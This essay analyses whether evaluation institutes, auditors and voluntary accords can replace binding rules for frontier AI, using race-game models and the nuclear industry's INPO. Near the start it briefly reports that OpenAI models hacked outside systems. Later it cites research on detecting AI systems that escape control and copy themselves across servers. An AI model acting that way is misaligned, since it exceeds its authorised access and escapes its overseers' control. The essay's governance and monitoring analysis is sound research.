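# Advisory and evaluation bodies as alternatives to binding regulation of frontier AI

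## What advisory and evaluation bodies are, and the case for relying on them

Advisory and evaluation bodies study or test AI systems and report what they find, but have no legal power to make a company act on it. Some belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, are evaluation institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Others are private auditors, research groups or panels of scientists. The usual alternative is a binding rule, a legal requirement backed by a penalty or an order for anyone who breaks it. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has so far relied mainly on advisory and evaluation bodies, and people in and around the industry disagree about whether that can be enough.

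The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy scholar Dean Ball (2025) gives several reasons for starting with frontier AI. New and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear there first, so a government that monitors it can learn early what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. The companies are also fairly easy to monitor under the law because there are few of them, and other developers are likely to follow their practices.

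An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers may score how far it gets on a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, or try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the model's release. A safety framework is a company's own document stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company can rewrite this document unless a law restricts this.

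Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. In July of that year seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, public promises that no law required them to make or keep. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain set up its institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. President Trump revoked several Biden-era directives in January 2025 and released an AI Action Plan on 23 July, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. California enacted a disclosure law that September. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before a release, according to Latham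 & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). After a run of safety failures in which OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that formalises industry self-regulation. On 3 December the same companies agreed that by the end of the month they would hire outside auditors, private organisations that check a developer's safety claims or practices. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

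### Degrees of compulsion

It helps to compare designs on a scale where each step takes one more choice away from the developer, because "voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse.

1. Published advice. Experts report and recommend, and nobody has to give them anything. The institution that the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes would have about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year, and would study actors, incentives and institutions without any access to companies' models.
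2. Voluntary testing. A developer hands over a model because it chooses to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to CAISI on this basis, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.
3. A duty to disclose. The law obliges a developer to publish or report certain facts, but outsiders get no access to the model itself. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.
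4. A duty to be tested. The developer can no longer refuse. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models and lets the European Commission run its own.
5. The power to block a release. A developer needs permission first, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. Trump's June order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements of this sort for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

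A duty to disclose is a binding rule, though a narrow one, so a person can oppose licensing and still support a law that requires disclosure. Proposals for light governance often include such a duty. The policy paper *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments adopt reporting requirements and information-gathering authorities as soon as possible, arguing that they build the state's capacity without much hindering innovation.

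The scale leaves out a distinction that is just as important in designing such a body. The power to obtain information is separate from the powers to publish it and to act on it, though people often assume that a body with the first also has the others. Under Trump's June order, for example, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must maintain a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of AI models, and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Officials may learn a great deal this way, but the public will see little of it, and the officials gain no licensing power to hold a model back.

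Outsiders can have the opposite problem, because they are free to publish but have little information to publish. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed fourteen practitioners and listed twelve kinds of trace that an AI system operating outside human control might leave. Anyone can collect some of these, such as conversation logs that users post online, but many of the most telling ones, including internal logs, stay with the companies. The paper rates the feasibility of detecting a system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself across servers as low from open sources and high with regulatory access. By these ratings, a legal power to obtain information would make such systems easier to detect.

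The White House accord leaves the power to act with the company. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and a committee of the company's board evaluates the auditor's reports. If auditors find something alarming but have no right to publish it, they can warn only the people who hired them.

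### The claim, and the arguments for it

The strong version of the case for these bodies is that evaluation, transparency and emergency readiness are enough for developers to coordinate. Developers need to coordinate because each one's best choice depends on what the others do, so all may end up less careful than they would like. A company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. It might gladly wait if its rivals waited too, but it cannot see whether they are waiting.

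A neutral tester gives everyone the same measurement of how dangerous the models are and how well their safeguards work. Publishing the results lets rivals, customers and investors see them. Emergency readiness, which means plans, contacts, exercises and authority arranged before a serious incident, provides a prepared response when the results are bad. Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. Under this approach, each developer takes care without being ordered to, because it can see the others taking care.

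Alygn, a new organisation that wants to be such an institution, argues that every complex, high-risk industry has eventually built a neutral body to solve this coordination failure, and that AI has not. Its founders cite aviation, where no airline could credibly investigate its own accidents. They are describing their own product, and the comparison is incomplete, because aviation's accident investigators work alongside regulators who can ground an aircraft. The reasoning also has a gap, because better information helps a developer that would be careful if it knew its rivals were, but does much less to restrain one that would cut corners anyway.

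Few people who argue for non-coercive bodies defend the claim in this strong form. Some of their reasons support a permanent arrangement, while others support only a first stage.

One argument for relying on these bodies is that the science of AI safety is too young to write into law. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and he expects piecemeal solutions rather than a perfect one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methodologies that do not yet exist. A legislature that mandates a test nobody knows how to run will probably get paperwork rather than meaningful results. But voluntary testers lack the same methods, so a clean result from them means no more than one from a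 regulator. The argument favours doing the research first but does not settle what should come after.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, argues that technical progress is outpacing policy and regulation cycles and that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, so business and civil society must in some cases fill the gap. Ball explains how rules can become outdated. Legislators usually define a frontier model by some technical threshold. When developers began to get large gains from additional training after the main training run, producing the so-called reasoning models, many existing thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Companies also update their models almost weekly, so it is unclear what counts as "the model". He proposes overseeing the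 company instead of the model, an approach that a statute could adopt as easily as an advisory body could.

The same thresholds can also do harm by covering too many firms. Ball warns that because the frontier keeps moving, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A mistaken recommendation does less harm because people can ignore it, though they can also ignore a correct one.

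Expertise is another reason to rely on these bodies. Cibralic and colleagues observe that private firms hold most of the frontier research, so any government tester depends on them for knowledge as well as access. Companies may speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. Ball adds that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety findings directly with each other, and that a third party, public or private, could carry the information between them.

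The bluntest argument for advisory bodies is that they are more politically feasible than binding rules. Trump's June order asks developers only for voluntary cooperation, yet Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. The literature review *International AI Institutions* notes a similar trend in US policy abroad, towards nonbinding international agreements in place of treaties. Feasibility changes, though. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework while temporarily overriding some state laws. Even the signatories of the September accord left room in its text for later legislation. Basu reports that Anthropic's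 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In Ball's scheme, the government authorises private bodies to certify developers, who join by choice and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball offers this substantial legal benefit, rather than relying on information and goodwill, because he thinks developers need an incentive to opt in.

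### Objections

Competition is the obvious difficulty, because a company that delays a release in response to a test result loses sales without compensation. OpenAI concedes in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that this pressure will probably grow. It reports early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and expects this to intensify rivalry among developers and among nations. It concludes that governments need more visibility and independent oversight.

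Companies also choose which voluntary schemes to join. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event in September but did not sign the accord. Yet Microsoft is one of the five companies that had sent models to CAISI. A body that relies on consent may therefore know least about the developers it most needs to examine.

The third worry is that these bodies depend on the companies they examine. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord that Meta then signed, and each signatory hires its own auditor. Bollinger and colleagues identify sustained funding from outside the industry as the single most valuable change for independent monitoring. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, argues that corporate self-regulation alone cannot protect the public. The advocacy group ARI proposes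 that government set binding standards and have its own examiners check every developer. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market is robust enough to resist capture by the companies they check, and government would keep the final judgement throughout.

### Institutional reform and resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) sets out a position that fits neither side of this dispute. The paper announces a research organisation, STABL, and places it on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. Others treat existing professions and organisations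 as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Starting from there, they ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. They think existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but also need serious reform. Two of the three had laid some of the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

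They favour a broad portfolio of defences against risk, of which alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, is only one part. They consider resilience, roughly society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected part and argue that it must become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, holding back one company's release achieves less than its advocates hope, and preparation by hospitals, banks and network operators becomes more valuable. Evaluation bodies would still have plenty to do, including looking for early warnings of AI automating AI research, as STABL itself intends to do. This does not make law unnecessary, since reforming an institution can mean giving it legal powers it lacks.

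## Identifying the coordination problem

The benefit of better information depends on whether each developer would be careful if it knew its rivals were being careful. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this condition precise.

Suppose two laboratories are building similar models. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to be Careful, finishing its safety tests before it moves on, or Fast, skipping some of them. If both are Careful, each gets a payoff of R, and if both are Fast, each gets P. If only one is Fast, it gets T and its Careful rival gets S. A payoff covers everything the laboratory cares about, including sales, reputation and its own share of any harm. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that the laboratory cares about it.

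Assume that both prefer being Careful together to being Fast together, so R is above P, and that being the only Careful one is the worst outcome. These assumptions don't settle whether T, the payoff for being the only Fast one, is above or below R.

| A laboratory's payoff | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is Careful | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| It is Fast | T = 2 (assurance game) or T = 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | P = 1 |

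### When credible information is enough

When T is 2, each laboratory does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Being Careful with a Careful rival yields 3 rather than 2, and being Fast with a Fast rival yields 1 rather than 0. Economists call this an assurance game. Both laboratories can end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3, because each doubts that the other will be Careful.

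With these payoffs, care is the better choice for a laboratory that believes there is at least a 50% chance that its rival is Careful. An evaluator that raises this estimate from 30% to 90% changes the outcome without ordering anyone to do anything.

The laboratories could try to reassure each other directly, but their promises would not be very credible. A laboratory that plans to be Fast earns 2 instead of 1 if its rival is Careful, so it also has reason to promise to be Careful. Rivals may distrust warnings about danger for a similar reason. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with private evidence about an approaching risk, and finds that even compelling evidence can fail to produce joint action when rivals suspect the sender of exaggerating. This is a good argument for an outside tester, provided both laboratories trust the tester. A warning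 may also reveal how far the sender has got and lead rivals to speed up, a possibility that *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) explores.

### When the temptation remains

When T is 5, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory does better by being Fast whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a Careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a Fast one. If they meet only once, proof that the rival is Careful does not help, because it only confirms that a laboratory can gain a lead by being Fast. Both choose Fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being Careful.

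Both laboratories can have reason to stay Careful if they face the same choice round after round. Suppose both begin Careful and remain so until an evaluator reports a breach, after which both are Fast permanently. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a laboratory gives to the next round relative to this one, and let d be the probability that the evaluator detects a breach in the round when it happens. Assume that the evaluator never raises a false alarm and that the rival has no other way of finding out about a breach.

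A laboratory that breaks the arrangement gains T − R at once. With probability d it gets caught and then receives P instead of R in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. The breach does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

d × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Rearranging gives the detection rate that the evaluator needs:

d ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P))

With the payoffs in the table, T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition reduces to d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

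| Weight on the next round (δ) | Detection rate needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Below 0.5 | No detection rate is high enough |

An evaluator that misses three out of four breaches is still good enough at a weight of 0.8. This is probably the best formal case for bodies without powers, because nobody in it fines or forbids anything, and the penalty for a breach is that the rival stops being careful.

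However, if the laboratories ever carry out the penalty, the public is left with two Fast laboratories permanently. Both laboratories would also gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, and if they expect forgiveness, the threat deters neither. False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. If the evaluator wrongly reports a breach in 5% of rounds when both laboratories have been Careful, the detection rate it needs at δ = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and cooperation breaks down by accident after 20 rounds on average.

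With more frequent checks, each check can have a lower detection rate and still deter a breach. A laboratory that gives next year a weight of 0.6 gives the next quarter a weight of about 0.88. If it can change course every quarter and the evaluator checks every quarter, a breach gains it only three months' advantage before the next check, and the detection rate needed per check falls from 0.67 to about 0.14. Continuous access to a company may therefore be worth more to the designer of such a body than a very thorough annual examination.

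### Why the future may come to count for less

The weight δ is a laboratory's patience multiplied by its estimate of the chance that the race will continue for another round. If a laboratory has a patience of 0.9 and sees a 90% chance of another round, δ is 0.81, and the evaluator needs to catch 23% of breaches. If the chance of another round drops to 60%, δ falls to 0.54, and the evaluator must catch 85%.

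The race can end if one laboratory gains a decisive lead, one so large that nobody can catch up. That laboratory no longer has to worry about rivals speeding up again. AI that accelerates AI research, of which OpenAI already reports early signs, could bring such a lead closer, and believing that one is near affects behaviour in the same way. T probably rises at the same time, because the winner expects a larger prize.

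*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that compete for a final prize of 10,000 while sharing a market worth 4 a round. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If others discover that it is unsafe, customers avoid its product for that round, but it can still win the prize. In a race of 100 rounds against a safe rival, the prize is worth 150 a round to the unsafe developer, before allowing for disasters, and the market is worth at most 2.4. Being exposed every round would therefore reduce its income by less than 2%. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 a round, and the developer would lose almost all its income. Publishing bad results may thus restrain companies that depend on ordinary sales but have little effect on companies that think the race is nearly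 over.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour became less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest. That result comes from populations of 100 or more developers, in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. It is hard to apply to the handful of frontier companies, which can watch each other and change their behaviour.

If no later round matters, something else, such as a fine, has to deter the breach. If the evaluator catches a quarter of breaches, the fine would have to be at least (T − R)/d, or 2/0.25 = 8, to remove the temptation. That is more than the whole payoff of 5 that a lone Fast laboratory receives, because the laboratory escapes the fine three times out of four. A body that only advises cannot impose such a fine. Better detection would reduce the amount, but even if the evaluator caught every breach, the fine would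 have to be at least 2.

### Which game the developers are in

It is unclear from the public statements whether T is above or below R. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon demand a slowdown, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. That would be true in either game, because a lone Careful laboratory gets the lowest payoff in both.

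Other remarks point towards an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. According to Lawfare, one market-leading company has gone further and written that it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do so. Taken at face value, these remarks mean that T is below R. But a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since it earns 5 instead of 1 if its rival believes it and slows down.

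The labs are also asking for more than information. Fortune (2026) reports that they want neutral guidance with government backing that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company sure that it was in an assurance game would need the verification but not necessarily the rules.

The example with two laboratories leaves out governments, which have their own payoffs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who believes this thinks a lead is decisive and gives little weight to later rounds. Evidence that American companies are treating each other fairly would not change his mind.

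The game can also change as the models become more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they choose to stop permanently. Progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While this risk is small relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if the other also stops. The same change would occur in the example above if going Fast alone carried a more than 40% chance of a disaster that wiped out the payoff, because T would fall from 5 to below 3. An evaluator that convinces both laboratories of a danger they had underestimated may therefore achieve more than one that only certifies who has followed the rules.

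*Racing to Ruin* also shows that whether the race ends can depend on how quickly each firm detects that the other has stopped. If detection is immediate, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and follow. If detection is very slow, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Yet faster detection can also make the outcome worse when firms trust each other only moderately. Such firms may prefer to wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped, and they lose less by waiting when detection is quicker. This can eliminate an outcome in which both would have stopped early, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. With very low trust, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. The model does not let firms restart after stopping,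 and it assumes that both know the risk and that stopping ends it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes the first of these restrictions. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. Both firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, and an advisory body has most to offer here because it might help the firms settle on the better one. Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 4% a year and that safety research moves at half the top speed. Keeping pace with it would cost the firms half of that growth, so it becomes the better option for the pair once racing carries an effective risk of about 2% a year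 of losing everything.

That calculation includes only the firms' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. They also find that a delay between building a capability and deploying it makes pacing harder, because a firm can gain a larger hidden lead before its rival responds. Tests that begin shortly before a release would leave most of that delay in place. Fudenberg and Koh treat the rate of safety progress as fixed, so their model doesn't cover what happens when a company moves researchers from capabilities to safety.

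Firms may keep racing even if they know the race is a bad bet. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks. In the model, firms race when the market is above a certain size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Candidate remedies include mergers, limits on resources and ways to bind firms to their commitments, none of which is simply a matter of better information. Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back a product to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

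### When knowing more raises the danger

Evaluators measure how capable models are as well as whether rivals are taking care, and capability measurements can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic result, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

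Armstrong and colleagues derive the chance of disaster under three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position sees only an even chance of winning and has less reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's positions, a leader that is far ahead can take precautions, but one with a close rival cuts them to stay in front. Complete ignorance is always safest. Full openness is usually the most dangerous, but the lower row shows that when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, it is safer for them to know about each other than only about themselves.

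The model is a poor guide to some parts of an evaluator's work because it assumes that teams choose only once, that the best score is certain to win, and that no outsider can confirm that a team has taken its precautions. Its result is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing a ranking of capabilities than against publishing whether a company has completed its tests. Armstrong and colleagues also observe that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement requires.

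*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; final version 2024) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states compete, and a number m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1, on a scale where full safety lowers its score by 1, wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

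This change reverses much of the earlier finding. Learning about a rival can slow a race if the two turn out to be far apart, or intensify it if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge above m = 6 and safer below it. They give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile programme and rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness might have prevented the rush. In 1957, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close and set off the space race.

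These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. In the model, states also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot retaliate in a later round. Still, the model raises a problem for the repeated game. As a decisive lead gets closer, states give less weight to later rounds, so the risk of detection deters them less. Publishing capabilities is also most likely to do harm at this point.

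### Promises with penalties attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers can solve the problem by making promises to each other. It models a race in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but may lose everything in a setback. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, its formulas give three zones. Below a setback risk of about 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and they choose it. Above about 78%, safe development is better for the group, and they choose that. Between the two, safe development is better for the group but developers drift towards unsafe work, so only this middle zone calls for intervention.

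A penalty on all unsafe work would help in the middle zone but suppress useful risk-taking in the low zone. With a new technology, a regulator probably cannot tell the zones apart and may well penalize unsafe work in both. Han and colleagues therefore model voluntary safety commitments, which take effect only if both sides accept them. Developers that decline may work unsafely without punishment, while those that accept and then cheat face a sanction that slows them down, imposed by either the other party or an outside institution. In simulations, this arrangement improved safety in the middle zone compared with punishment alone and avoided over-regulation in the low zone.

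The model supports commitments that developers enter voluntarily but that are then enforced, not the purely voluntary ones the title might suggest. One of its five strategies is to promise safety and always cheat, and the sanction is meant to counter developers that do this. The White House accord is also voluntary to join but has no equivalent sanction. The simulations also assume that whoever punishes cheating can see it, though in practice detecting it is the evaluator's hardest task. They count only the developers' losses from a setback. If they included harm to other people, risk-taking would be collectively best under a narrower range of conditions, and a developer that openly declines to commit would no longer be harmless.

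### An experiment on falling behind

All these results rest on assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into such a race. Their analysis covers 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them by one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players received half each.

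Participants also earned a payoff in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But choosing Unsafe raised the risk of a setback at the end, in which a player who had won or tied lost everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%.

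In a single round, then, two players who both chose Unsafe earned more than two who both chose Safe, unlike in the example with two laboratories. Over a whole race, the order could change depending on the maximum risk. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

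Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The design may partly explain this. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even in the most dangerous version.

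The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks.

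The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. It just reached statistical significance when the analysis accounted for each participant's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just been Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction, and being ahead was associated with a slightly higher chance of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal. They also note that the race was short and that setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, never the opponent or the public. People recruited online and playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board.

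The experiment is directly relevant to bodies that only inform, because participants could always see their opponent's last action, progress, payoff and accumulated risk. This is better information than any evaluator is likely to provide about a real company, yet participants still chose Unsafe often in all three versions. Nobody played without this information, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Participants also had no way to make commitments or impose sanctions. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns among the additions that future experiments should try.

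## What bodies without powers have achieved in other industries

Unlike the participants in that experiment, companies can make commitments and let others check them. Three American industries have decades of experience to learn from. Nuclear operators created a body to inspect their plants. Chemical companies promised to improve but let no outsider check whether they had. Transport companies receive recommendations from a government investigator that cannot enforce them.

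### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission recommended that a new regulatory agency prescribe strict standards, and urged the industry to set and police its own as well. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees writes that the industry united partly "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

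The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in detail how INPO works when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill. At the time, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Its 26 member utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and a team of about 20 people inspected each site every 24 months. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they inspected.

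INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, and did not publish the grades. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

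The grades also affected insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, reviewed them at least once a year and charged highly rated sites less. It required customers to be active INPO members or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option.

By 2010 the industry had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. The oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was inspecting the same plants throughout. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 1991 that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations, but it found no evidence that the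 NRC used them in place of its own inspections.

INPO's former president Zack Pate (2015) points to another influence, the US Navy's nuclear programme under Admiral Hyman Rickover. By about 1990, 65 INPO employees had served in the programme, including nine of the top eleven executives. Many plant operators and two successive NRC chairmen had also served in it. Pate is not a neutral judge of INPO's success, but his account suggests that inspectors, operators and regulators already shared a strict idea of safety before INPO began grading.

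The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of INPO's influence over an unwilling operator. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and wrote to the utility, Philadelphia Electric. A year later, another INPO study found that performance was still declining, according to the campaign group TMIA. In June 1986, according to an NRC document, the NRC fined the utility $200,000 for a series of errors by licensed operators, which it linked to a "generally complacent attitude". On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

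The utility then submitted a plan for restarting the reactors. A panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The oil spill commission describes this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But for more than two years before the shutdown, INPO had been unable to get the plant's managers to fix the problems, and the regulator's fine had not been enough either. INPO's criticism became decisive once the reactors were closed and the utility needed permission to restart them.

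Other operators did respond to INPO without being ordered to. According to the NRC's notes of a meeting with INPO, the Hatch plant shut down voluntarily after an INPO evaluation, which the regulator considered prudent.

### Chemicals: promises without inspection

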